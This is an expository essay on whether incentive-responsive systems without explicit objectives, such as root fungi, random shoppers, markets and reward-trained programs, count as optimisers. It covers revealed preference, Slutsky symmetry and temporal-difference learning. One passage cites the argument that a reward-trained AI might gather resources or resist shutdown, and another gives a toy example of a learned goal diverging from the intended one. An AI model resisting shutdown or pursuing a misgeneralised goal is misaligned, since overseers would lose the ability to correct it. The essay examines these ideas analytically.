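# Whether systems that respond to incentives but lack an objective count as optimisers

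## What incentives, objectives and optimisers are

Many systems change what they do when prices or rewards change, including shoppers, firms, laboratory animals and computer programs that learn by trial and error. People who study these systems often call them optimisers, meaning roughly that they push towards whatever scores best by some standard. The label is easy to accept when a system has a goal and works towards it. People disagree about whether it also fits a system that responds to rewards but has no goal, and much of the disagreement arises because different fields use the word differently.

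A root fungus shows the difficulty. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi collect phosphorus from the soil and pass it to a plant, and the plant supplies them with carbon in return. Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, grew one of these fungi on carrot root in a dish with three compartments. The root stayed in one compartment. The fungus could spread into the other two, where the researchers had placed phosphorus that carried fluorescent tags, a different colour on each side. Every dish held the same total amount, but the split between the two sides was 50:50, 70:30 or 90:10. After 60 days, the dishes with an even split showed no clear net movement of phosphorus between the sides. Where the split was uneven, phosphorus had moved on balance from the rich side to the poor side. And the poor side was where the fungus gained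 more for each unit it handed over, going by how much it had grown there. (It gets all its carbon from the root, so growth is a fair stand-in for payment.)

The fungus behaves much as a sensible merchant would, but it has no brain, and Whiteside and colleagues leave open how it combines information from distant parts of its network. They point to evidence that slime moulds and some fungi coordinate through rhythmic pulses, without central control. They also treat a better return of carbon as only a possible explanation for the behaviour until someone can track the carbon directly. In *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*, Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues (2026) followed about a hundred growing networks with a robotic imaging system. They estimated that, on average, the fungi hand over phosphorus roughly in proportion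 to the carbon they receive. Either a fixed rule or a flexible strategy could produce that proportion, so the newer measurements do not show which one the fungi use.

The fungus plainly responds to incentives, but it is unclear whether it wants anything, or aims at anything even in a weak sense. To decide whether it is an optimiser, we have to say what incentives and objectives are, and what it would take for the fungus to have an objective.

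### The basic terms

Economics textbooks tend to include a motive in their definition of an incentive. Macmillan's *Principle #4*, from an introductory text, defines an incentive as "anything that offers rewards to people who change their behavior" and describes people who respond to one as exploiting a chance to make themselves better off. On that wording, anything that responds to an incentive already wants something. The demand curve gives a more neutral version. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, people buy less of something when it gets more expensive. In this neutral sense, a system responds to an incentive if its behaviour shifts towards an option when that option offers a larger return or requires less in exchange, whatever the reason for the shift.

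An objective is a function that ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, with higher numbers being better, so one can judge behaviour by how high it scores. Suppose a baker spends $1 making each loaf and sells 100 loaves a day, minus 20 for every dollar of the price. At $2 a loaf, she sells 60 loaves and makes a profit of $60. At $3 she sells 40 and makes $80, and at $4 she sells 20 and makes $60. If profit is the objective, $3 is the best price.

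The gradient is the direction in which a function rises fastest. With a single price to set, there are only two directions, up and down, and the gradient shows which one raises profit and how steeply. At $2, each extra cent on the price adds about 40 cents to the baker's profit. She can find the best price without drawing the whole curve, by repeatedly checking the slope and moving a little way uphill. If each step is a hundredth of the slope, her price goes from $2 to $2.40, then $2.64, then $2.78, and the steps shrink as the curve flattens near $3. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Each has its own slope, and the usual training methods adjust them all at once.

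A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. It can be as short as "heater on below 19 degrees, off above 21", or it can involve working through hundreds of possible plans. Reward, in AI, is a number that a learning system receives after it acts and that changes its later behaviour. The definition doesn't require the system to enjoy reward or hope for it, though the everyday word suggests both. Standard accounts of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, describe the learner as trying to maximise its total reward, but that description is disputed.

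### Three ways to lack an objective

Almost no system lacks an objective if that means that no function fits its behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that even a bottle cap maximises a function that gives 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the same point with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, since an observer could still call 20 degrees its goal. A function that gives every outcome zero also fits any system's behaviour, because nothing the system does could have scored higher.

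An as-if objective is one that an observer can fit to a system's behaviour, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to it. As-if objectives are easy to find, so the claim that none fits is meaningful only if the candidates are limited. Suppose the candidates are fixed rankings of three fruits, with no ties. If a person chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, no candidate fits these choices, because the apple would have to rank above itself.

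A different claim is that a function fits a system's behaviour well but nothing inside the system represents it. Imagine a noughts-and-crosses program that consists of a table with one move for every position. If the moves are good, the program never loses, and an observer who assumes that it is trying to avoid losing will predict its results perfectly. But the program only looks up moves and never compares outcomes. A represented objective exists inside the system in some form, and the system uses it to choose, as a chess program does when it scores the positions its possible moves lead to. *Goal-Directedness*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes the table-like case as "implicit" goal-directedness, in which the policy maps situations directly to actions and the surroundings still end up in a particular state.

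Telling an as-if objective from a represented one is hard in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, sort existing methods into those based on behaviour and those that probe a system's internal states, and conclude that neither kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the run is consistent with all three. This is a good objection to inferring one precise goal from a single run, but it has less force when an experimenter can swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand and see what changes.

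The objective may also be real but belong to something else. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched through possible designs for one that would. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the purpose a system was shaped for from any goal the system itself pursues. On their account, every AI system has a purpose but may or may not have a goal. In another of their examples, plants carry out routines that natural selection favoured, without trying to achieve anything.

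The same object can have an objective in one of these senses and lack one in another. The bottle cap has a trivial as-if objective and no represented objective, but its designer had a genuine objective.

### Where the system ends

If the designer counts as part of the system, the system has a represented objective. So whether a system has a represented objective depends on where one draws its boundary. In AI, the most important boundary is between the training process and the trained policy.

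The training process uses reward to adjust a policy. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and the process changes the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Developers eventually stop training and put the resulting trained policy to use. The trained policy still acts, but reward no longer changes it.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers does adapt.

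The same is true of programs that learn from reward. Suppose a program has learned to get through a maze, and its left and right controls are then swapped. Without further training, the learned policy turns the wrong way at every corner. If training resumes, the wrong turns no longer lead to reward, so the policy changes until the program can find the exit again. Kenton and colleagues therefore class the whole training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. A policy would be an exception if it had learned during training to notice such changes and correct for them.

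Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm as an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. The network it produces may or may not run a search of its own. "It maximises reward" could therefore be true of the training process but false of the trained network.

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that any verdict about agency depends on a set of choices by the observer, including where to draw the boundary. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They call such choices arbitrary. Verdicts do depend on them, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know what a thermostat will do after the heater changes has a good reason to leave its designers outside the boundary,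 since they are not there to fix it.

### Five cases and four families of definition

Five systems bring out most of the disagreements:

- A shopper who chooses at random within a budget. When onions get dearer the same money buys fewer of them, so the shopper's average purchase falls, as *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains in its account of a 1962 paper by the economist Gary Becker.
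- A thermostat, which switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. What the heating costs makes no difference to it, so it is a useful comparison: its goal is easy to name, but no price or reward moves it.
- A rat that presses a lever from habit. Pressing brought food in the past, and the sight of the lever now triggers the press, whatever the food is currently worth to the rat.
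- A market, where a higher price lets more firms cover their costs and stay in business, so that supply grows even if no firm had planned for it.
- A neural network that owes its behaviour to training by reward, such as a chatbot whose developers scored its answers and reinforced the better ones.

The definitions fall into four broad families. Some require only that an objective fit the system's behaviour well enough to help explain or predict it. Convergence definitions require that the system move predictably towards a small set of end states. Adaptation definitions, such as Kenton and colleagues', require that the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Internal search definitions, such as Hubinger and colleagues', require that the system search through its options and rank them by an objective it represents.

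These can give opposite answers about simple programs. *Two senses of “optimizer”* contrasts a linear program solver with a basic reinforcement learner. The solver runs an optimisation algorithm to find the best answer to a formal problem, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a list of requirements, but it doesn't push the world in any particular direction. The learner only keeps a table of how much reward its actions have brought, and it comes to push its surroundings steadily in one direction without running an optimisation algorithm internally. The four families also don't cover every possibility. *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists more than a dozen questions to ask about an unclear case, including whether the system has an explicit model of the world and how well it keeps working when its surroundings change.

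### Why the answer matters

When people call something an optimiser, they expect it to look for a new route to the same end when the old one closes, and to take up a better option once it learns of one. A system that merely responds to incentives may do neither.

Economists can predict that people will buy fewer onions when the price rises, whether shoppers maximise anything or choose at random. But they also infer people's welfare from their purchases, assuming that people buy what they judge best for themselves. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* observes that Becker's argument undermines this inference, although Becker never took it that way. If random choices produce the same demand curve, the curve by itself is not evidence that anyone is better off.

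Arguments about AI have a similar gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that training a system with reward does not establish that it maximises reward in use, so anyone who argues from its incentives has to identify the criterion by which it decides and explain why that criterion is the relevant one. This applies, for example, to the argument that a program trained with reward will gather resources or resist shutdown because doing so would bring it more reward.

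In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, a program learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, earning 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. It then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If it has learned to aim at doors, it goes to a blue door, but if it has learned to aim at red things, it walks past the door to a red object. A program with no represented objective, that had only learned which way to turn in response to what it sees, might do neither and get stuck in a corner. All three programs could have earned the same reward in training.

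## Fitting a utility function to responses to prices

Economists can test whether a shopper's purchases are maximising without examining how she decides what to buy. A utility function is an objective that gives every bundle of goods a score. Her purchases count as maximising if, under some utility function, she always bought the highest-scoring bundle she could afford. Passing the test therefore shows only that she buys as if she had an objective. Shoppers can still fail, because economists limit the utility functions they consider, usually to those that depend only on quantities and score more goods above fewer.

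### What purchases reveal

In the terms of *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. The preference is strict if the other basket would have left her with change, because she could have had that basket and something more.

Suppose apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and a shopper spends $100 on 40 apples and 20 bananas. A week later the prices are swapped, and she spends $100 on 20 apples and 40 bananas. In each week the other basket would have cost only $80, so she strictly preferred the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second. No candidate utility function can score each basket above the other, so none fits her choices.

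Longer cycles fail for the same reason. A shopper might reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A without contradicting herself on any single pair. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every such cycle that contains at least one strict preference. Anyone who maximises a utility function satisfies GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that some utility function fits any finite list of prices and purchases that contains no such cycle. GARP is therefore the only consequence of maximisation for such data, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) puts it.

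Afriat's proof also shows how to build the utility function. Suppose the shopper had instead bought more of whatever was cheap: 20 apples and 60 bananas in the first week, then 60 apples and 20 bananas in the second. A basket's score is the lower of its costs at the two weeks' prices. Her first basket costs $100 at the first week's prices and $140 at the second week's, so it scores 100. Every other basket she could have afforded that week cost at most $100, so none scores higher. The same holds for the second week, so the function fits her choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method for longer lists of observations. Each observation supplies a flat plane, a set of inequalities fixes the planes' heights and slopes, and the utility at each point is the height of the lowest plane there.

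A function built this way is always continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, each extra unit adds less utility than the last). *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this a remarkable feature of the theorem, because nobody has to assume them. It also means that a finite record of purchases can't show whether the shopper's real utility function, if there is one, has these properties.

A pass is informative only if the prices gave the shopper real chances to contradict herself. With only two shopping trips, a contradiction is possible only if each basket was affordable on the other trip, so a shopper whose income rises a lot between trips will pass whatever she buys. The economist Hal Varian also showed in 1988 that GARP may rule out nothing when some prices or purchases are unobserved, a result that *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) cites.

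### The Slutsky conditions

A list of purchases covers only the prices that happened to occur. Suppose an economist instead knows the shopper's whole demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of prices and income. The economist can then test whether she maximises a utility function using only her responses to small changes in prices and income. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1971 that her demand maximises some utility function if and only if her Slutsky matrix, which describes these responses, is symmetric and negative semi-definite at every combination of prices and income. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (Kono, 2025) starts from this theorem.

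The Slutsky matrix is a table with one row and one column for each good. The entry in the coffee row and the tea column answers a particular question. If the price of tea rises slightly, and the shopper receives just enough extra money to go on affording her old basket, how much does her coffee purchase change for each dollar of the price rise? In symbols, the entry for goods i and j is

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j · ∂x_i/∂w

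where x is a quantity, p a price and w her budget. The plain response to the price rise is ∂x_i/∂p_j. A shopper who buys x_j units needs x_j extra cents to make up for a one-cent rise, and the rest of the formula adds what she does with that money.

Negative semi-definiteness means that compensated purchases never move towards what has become more expensive. If only the price of tea rises, a shopper who is fully compensated for the rise won't buy more tea. If several prices change slightly at once, multiplying each price change by the change in that good's compensated purchases and adding the results can't give a positive total.

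Symmetry requires cross-effects to match. If adding a dollar to the price of tea leads the compensated shopper to buy three more packets of coffee, adding a dollar to the price of coffee must lead her to buy three more packets of tea. Why a sensible shopper should satisfy this is much less obvious, and the data are less clear about whether people do. *Bounded Rationality and Animal Spirits* (Garnier-Brun, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2022) reviews tests on national consumption in the United States and the Netherlands that supported negative semi-definiteness but were inconclusive about symmetry. It also cites a study which found that single people satisfied symmetry but couples violated it, roughly as one would expect if a couple has two sets of preferences and no common utility function.

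### Pushes that come from no function

The reason for symmetry applies to anything that responds to local pushes, whether from prices, rewards or currents in water.

An arrow at every point on a map can show the direction and strength of the push there. If the arrows are the gradient of some function, they point uphill on a landscape whose height is the value of that function. The height gained along any route is then the sum, over its small steps, of each step's length times the push in that direction, with steps against the push counted as negative. A closed loop ends at the height where it began, so its total must be zero. But if every step of a loop goes with the push, the total is positive, so the arrows can't be the gradient of any function.

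A whirlpool has such a loop. Let the push at the point (x, y) be −y to the east and x to the north. On a circle of radius 1 around the centre, the push always points anticlockwise along the circle and has strength 1. A cork that completes one lap gains about 6.28, the length of the circle, and is back where it started. The cork responds to a definite push at every point, but no height function increases all along its path.

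Checking tiny squares is enough to cover every loop. Someone walking anticlockwise round a square with sides of length h gains from the eastward push along the bottom and loses to the eastward push along the top. These cancel unless the eastward push changes from south to north. Likewise, the northward pushes on the right and left sides cancel unless the northward push changes from west to east. The net gain is h² times the difference between those two rates of change, so it is zero only if the rates are equal. In the whirlpool, the eastward push falls by 1 for each unit north and the northward push rises by 1 for each unit east, so the check fails everywhere.

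Smooth pushes on a region without holes are the gradient of a function exactly when these rates match at every point, for every pair of directions. Two directions give one equation to satisfy, three give three, and a thousand give 499,500. Slutsky symmetry is the same condition applied to demand. A utility maximiser's compensated demand is the gradient, with respect to prices, of the least money she needs to stay equally well off. The effect of one good's price on her compensated demand for another must therefore equal the effect of the second good's price on her compensated demand for the first.

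### A shopper who knows only her exchange ratios

Shoppers may well be guided by how they value goods at the moment. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, revisits consumer theories from before the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras brought utility maximisation into economics. In the older theories, a person has a sense of what each good is worth to her, given what she currently holds. The ratios between these values are the rates at which she is willing to swap goods. If her ratios differ from the ratios of market prices, she trades, which changes her holdings and therefore her values. She stops when her ratios match the market's.

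Hosoya finds that economists added two axioms to this picture when they assumed a utility function. Provided the consumer's values change smoothly enough, her stopping points are the choices of a utility maximiser if and only if she satisfies both axioms.

Under the weak weak axiom, if a person holding bundle x would rather move away from bundle y, then a person with the same tastes holding y must want to move towards x. Someone who values each good in proportion to how much of it she has breaks this rule. If she has two units of one good and one of another, she wants to trade the scarcer good for more of the plentiful one, which takes her away from the bundle with the amounts reversed. If she starts from that bundle, she likewise wants to move away from the first. Her valuations are still the gradient of a function, half the sum of the squared quantities. But suppose both goods cost $1 and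 she has $2 to spend. When she holds one unit of each, the ratio of her valuations matches the ratio of the prices, so this is a resting point. It is also where the function is lowest on her budget line, and spending everything on either good would give a higher value. So valuations can be the gradient of a function without the resting point being its maximum.

The other is Ville's axiom, named after the mathematician Jean Ville. It forbids closed loops in which every step feels like an improvement to the consumer. It is slightly looser than the whirlpool test because it depends only on the ratios at which she will swap goods, and doubling the length of an arrow doesn't change those ratios.

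Three goods are enough to break Ville's axiom. Suppose a person always swaps bananas and cherries one for one, but values an apple at as many bananas as she has cherries. She starts with 5 apples, 10 bananas and 2 cherries, and a trader offers her swaps at her own rates:

- She gives up an apple for 2 bananas, and has 4 apples, 12 bananas and 2 cherries.
- She gives up 2 bananas for 2 cherries, and has 4 apples, 10 bananas and 4 cherries.
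- An apple is now worth 4 bananas to her, so she pays 4 bananas for one and has 5 apples, 6 bananas and 4 cherries.
- She gives up 2 cherries for 2 bananas, and has 5 apples, 8 bananas and 2 cherries.

She has lost two bananas through swaps that each seemed fair. The trader could add a sliver of banana to each offer, so that every swap seemed a gain, and still profit. If someone then returned the missing bananas, she would welcome that too, and would be back where she started after a series of steps that each seemed an improvement. Samuelson described a person with this sort of cycle as "easily cheated", and Hosoya proves that anyone who violates Ville's axiom is open to one. The loss depends on a trader who knows her rates and on her not noticing the pattern, so without such a trader the failure may do her little harm.

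With only two goods this can't happen. As long as she never considers extra goods bad, the bundles she regards as equally good form a downward-sloping curve. If we draw a straight line outwards from the origin and label each curve by how far along the line it crosses, the labels are a utility function. With three goods we can still draw such curves within any flat slice through the origin, but a path that follows them from slice to slice may return to the line at a different point from where it left.

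Hosoya proves that when there are three or more goods, the value rules that satisfy Ville's axiom are "nowhere dense", meaning that every rule has, arbitrarily close to it, a whole patch of rules that all violate the axiom. This is again because the axiom requires a certain table of the consumer's responses to be symmetric. With two goods the table has a single entry, so it is automatically symmetric, but with three goods two entries must be exactly equal. The weak weak axiom corresponds to negative semi-definiteness, which is an inequality and can still hold after small changes.

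Hosoya's result is about the space of possible rules. People's values are not a random draw from that space, so the result doesn't imply that hardly any people satisfy the axiom. A person could also miss exact symmetry by so little that no trader would bother with her. Still, the result shows that utility maximisation is more than a tidy way to describe anyone who knows what she would swap for what.

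Hosoya imagines a consumer who can't see her stopping point in advance and only moves in some direction that seems better from where she is. If her local responses are coherent, in that they satisfy both axioms, she settles at the stopping point whichever improving directions she takes, provided that her holdings of some good don't shrink towards zero. If she violates Ville's axiom, she can keep moving in directions that seem better and go round in circles for ever.

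### A shopper who chooses at random

Gary Becker's 1962 shopper puts pressure on the test from the opposite side. She has no preferences at all, and on average she passes.

*Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) gives a short derivation. A shopper divides her income between two goods by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, then spending that share on the first good and the rest on the second. If every number is equally likely, so is every point on her budget line. On average she spends half her income on the first good, so her average purchase of it is half her income divided by its price.

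With an income of 100 and prices of 2 and 1, she buys 25 of the first good and 50 of the second on average. If the first price rises to 4, her average purchase of that good falls to 12.5. Part of that fall comes from her being poorer. Raising her income to 150 removes this part, because she can then just afford the old average bundle at the new prices. With that income, she buys 18.75 of the first good on average, still less than 25.

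| Prices | Income | Mean purchase of first good | Mean purchase of second good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 and 1 | 100 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 4 and 1 | 150 | 18.75 | 75 |

These averages are exactly what a particular utility maximiser would buy. Her Cobb-Douglas utility function is the product of the square roots of the two quantities, so she spends half her income on each good at any prices. Becker's geometric argument required every point on the budget line to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that a similar result holds for any distribution of income shares. If the average share spent on a good is 30%, average demand is that of a maximiser who always spends 30% on it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the distribution stays the same when prices and income change.

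The average shopper also has matching cross-effects. At prices of 2 and 1, if the first price rises by $1, she needs $25 in compensation and spends half of it on 12.5 more units of the second good. If the second price rises by $1, she needs $50 and spends half of it on 12.5 more units of the first good. The effects have to match when there are only two goods, but the same calculation gives matching effects for any number of goods, so random shares also satisfy the symmetry condition that Hosoya finds so demanding.

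Single choices do not follow this pattern. In Peck's spreadsheet simulation, 4 of the 14 shoppers listed bought less of the first good after its price fell from 2 to 1, and 8 of the 14 bought more at a higher price in at least one comparison. Single choices can also fail the revealed preference test. Suppose a shopper happened to buy the average bundle of 25 and 50, and then faces the compensated price rise. If she now buys more than 25 of the first good, she has chosen a bundle that she could have bought for less before and turned down. She contradicts herself in this way whenever her random share is above two thirds, which happens one time in three.

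Becker also considered shoppers at the other extreme, who buy whatever they bought last time if they can. After the compensated price rise, shoppers who used to buy more than 25 of the first good can no longer afford their old baskets, while the others buy the same as before. Average purchases of the first good again fall. The blog Fresh Economic Thinking quotes his conclusion that downward-sloping demand curves come from "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well".

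The principle doesn't extend to every incentive. A price rise changes what the random shopper buys because it puts some options beyond her budget, but many incentives leave every option open and change only the consequences. Econlib discusses a pedestrian who can either open his wallet or keep walking. If he chooses at random, a mugger's threat doesn't affect his choice, because a threat works only on someone who takes it into account. Similarly, Becker's shopper responds to prices but wouldn't respond to a fine, unless the fine came out of her budget before she chose.

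### Averages, crowds and symmetry

Whether Becker's shopper counts as a maximiser therefore depends on whether the system is one shopper on one trip or the average over many. A conclusion about one may not hold for the other. As Kono notes, Arthur Lewbel proved in 2001 that average demand can be irrational when everyone in the population is rational, and vice versa.

Surveys make this worse because they often record each household only once. Kono shows that economists can never tell from such data whether the population's average Slutsky matrix is symmetric because, under some smoothness conditions, any purchases observed at each price and income could have come from a population whose average matrix is symmetric. Observing each person choose twice would fix the problem by showing how the same individual's purchases at different incomes are related.

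Garnier-Brun and colleagues go further and show that symmetry and rationality can each occur without the other. They use a formula from statistical physics, in which a shopper picks each affordable basket with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the basket's utility and β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 she is Becker's shopper, who is equally likely to pick any affordable basket. As β grows without limit, she becomes a perfect maximiser. They then show that the Slutsky matrix of her average purchases can be written using only the way her purchases vary at fixed prices. The entry for coffee and tea depends on how far her purchases of the two rise and fall together. That quantity is the same whichever good is named first, so the matrix is symmetric at every value of β, and its symmetry is no evidence that a lone shopper is rational.

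In their second model, many shoppers copy one another, so each one's taste for a product grows with the average amount that everyone buys. When the copying is weak, people spread their spending across products. Above a critical strength, they concentrate it on a few products that are desirable mainly because others want them. Near that strength, each person's Slutsky matrix becomes clearly asymmetric, even when β is infinite and nobody makes mistakes. The matrix remains negative semi-definite throughout. A price change alters what other people buy, which alters what each shopper wants, so her demand does not come from maximising a fixed utility function of her own basket.

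The shoppers in this model choose so as to raise the group's total utility, which few real shoppers do. Garnier-Brun and colleagues made that assumption to keep the mathematics tractable. When they simulated shoppers who cared only about their own utility, the same herding appeared, and they conjecture that the results about the Slutsky matrix carry over as well. The two models still count against inferring maximisation from a symmetric Slutsky matrix, because a shopper who picks baskets blindly has one and shoppers who maximise perfectly can lack one.

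### The as-if defence and its critics

Milton Friedman gave economists a reason not to worry about this when he argued in a 1953 essay that one should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, summarise the argument for shoppers as the claim that people don't consciously maximise utility but choose as if they did. Peck similarly thinks that economists mostly care about average behaviour, and that a maximiser is a convenient summary of it.

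Becker's result can support this defence, since it shows that the predictions hold even if people are irrational, but it can equally well undermine it. In *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) use Friedman's standard to argue against assuming that people maximise. A model of the market leaves out people's hair colour because the predictions are the same without it. If random shoppers also produce falling demand curves, then by the same reasoning the model should leave out rationality. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* asks why one shouldn't also assume that utility is purple. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that dropping rationality also means dropping the claim that markets leave people as well off as possible, because that claim needs people to choose what is good for them.

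This is convincing about falling demand curves. But Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer accept that a downward slope is only one prediction, and they list others, such as how spending on necessities and luxuries changes with income. The two models also make very different predictions about what one person will do on her next trip. Experimenters can test this difference, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, a later version of Moscati and Tubaro's paper, surveys six experiments that set random choice against rational choice. It concludes that the as-if defence is weak in several senses and has had a bad influence on how researchers design such experiments.

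The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in his 1962 reply to Becker. He granted that random shoppers buy less of a good when its price goes up, but asked why the price went up. In his view, prices move towards the level that balances supply and demand because people notice that their plans have failed and make better ones, which random shoppers never do. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, explains that Becker's consumers take prices as given, while the firms that set those prices presumably respond rationally to changes. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer answer that simulated markets of random traders can find sensible prices through their trading rules alone. Kirzner's objection is still useful because it shows that removing the objective from the shoppers can leave it in place elsewhere in the system.

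### Whether any behaviour could fail

These arguments all assume that a system can fail the test. In *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, Stahl (2014) argues that nothing fails if the definition of optimising is loose enough. Some economists had distinguished people who optimise, perhaps with errors, from people who follow rules of thumb. Stahl describes any behaviour as a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, and defines an action's utility as the logarithm of its probability. A standard formula for noisy maximisation then returns the original probabilities. For example, if someone picks tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, the utilities are about −0.36 and −1.20, and the formula converts these back to 70% and 30%.

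The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that everyone is an optimiser. Stahl says that being able to translate between two descriptions is no reason to prefer one. The translated utility also doesn't measure how well off anyone is, since it only restates what the person tends to do. The construction can never fail because it lets the utility of tea change with the situation. But a shopper can fail Afriat's test, because it requires the same function of apples and bananas to fit every week's shopping.

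The same trick works without any noise. It can even fit a utility function to the person whose choices among an apple, a banana and a cherry ran in a circle and so fitted no ranking of the fruits. Suppose the observer describes the outcomes more finely, as "an apple when the alternative was a banana", "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" and so on. Each of the six resulting outcomes appears in only one choice, so the observer can rank the three chosen outcomes above the three rejected ones. With fine enough descriptions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report a version of this worry from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, who calls revealed preference either a tautology or toothless. Nobody buys two different baskets at the same moment, and if time passes between purchases, one can always say that the shopper's tastes have changed.

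Sometimes, however, the finer description is the right one. Amartya Sen argued that choices can be judged consistent or inconsistent only by reference to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. In his example, a guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices make sense if she doesn't want to take the last apple, but look contradictory if the outcomes are described only as "an apple" and "nothing". Manners of this kind also make choice a less reliable guide to welfare. In an earlier example of Sen's, which Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer retell, a child who would have taken the smaller of two apples is upset when his friend takes the bigger one. The friend replies that the child has got what he wanted. But the child would have chosen the smaller apple out of a sense of duty, so his choice wouldn't show that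 he likes it better.

An observer who looks only at choices can't tell a polite guest from an erratic one. The difference lies in facts about the guest, for instance that the polite one would take the last apple if she heard there were more in the kitchen. An economist who wants the test for a utility function to be able to fail must therefore decide what counts as the same outcome before looking at the purchases. That some utility function fits is then a real finding about a shopper, but it always depends on that decision.

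## Learning rules that follow reward but climb no function

Programs that learn from reward seem more like optimisers than shoppers do. Textbooks describe them as maximising reward, and their learning rules resemble hill climbing because they shift the program's adjustable numbers slightly in some direction after each experience. As with compensated demand, these shifts are the gradient of a function only if their cross-effects match. In two of the best-known rules they generally don't, but we can infer little from this about whether reward goes up.

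### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, predicts how much reward a given policy will collect from each state, or situation the program can be in. It doesn't choose actions. In this total, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the third γ² times as much, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor.

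Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program currently predicts 5 from state A and 6 from state B. It moves from A to B and receives a reward of 1. The rule then takes three steps:

- It calculates a target for A, which is the reward plus the discounted prediction for B: 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.
- It subtracts the old prediction for A from the target, which gives an error of 1.4.
- It moves the prediction for A a fraction of the way towards the target. If the fraction is a tenth, the new prediction is 5.14.

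When a program has too many states to store a prediction for each one, it calculates its predictions from a smaller set of weights. The rule then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the prediction for A.

This rule resembles gradient descent on the squared error but uses only part of the gradient. The prediction for B is part of the target, so following the full gradient would lower it as well as raise the prediction for A. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) call such rules semi-gradient methods because they leave part of the gradient out. The prediction for B comes one step later and already reflects the reward, so it makes sense to use it to correct the earlier prediction and not the other way round.

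The rule need not follow the gradient of any other function either. Suppose the program walks round three rooms forever, from A to B to C and back to A, and stores a separate prediction for each. It is in each room a third of the time, so the average push on A's prediction is a third of (reward + 0.9 × B's prediction − A's prediction). Raising B's prediction by 1 therefore increases the push on A's by 0.3. But raising A's prediction by 1 does not change the push on B's, because the rule updates B's prediction using C's, not A's. These two effects would have to be equal if the pushes were the gradient of a function, so no such function exists.

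This example depends on one-way movement. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that the average update is an exact gradient if the program makes every move as often as its reverse, as it would when wandering at random through two-way corridors. A then learns from B as often as B learns from A. In this case, the rule descends a function that combines the squared error in the predictions with the squared error in the differences between predictions for successive states. Ollivier calls the condition quite restrictive, since the program must be able to undo any move.

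### Getting closer without following a gradient

Temporal-difference learning works in many cases where it isn't gradient descent. For example, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that when each prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, the weights settle at a fixed point, where the average update is zero. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) explains why the weights settle there.

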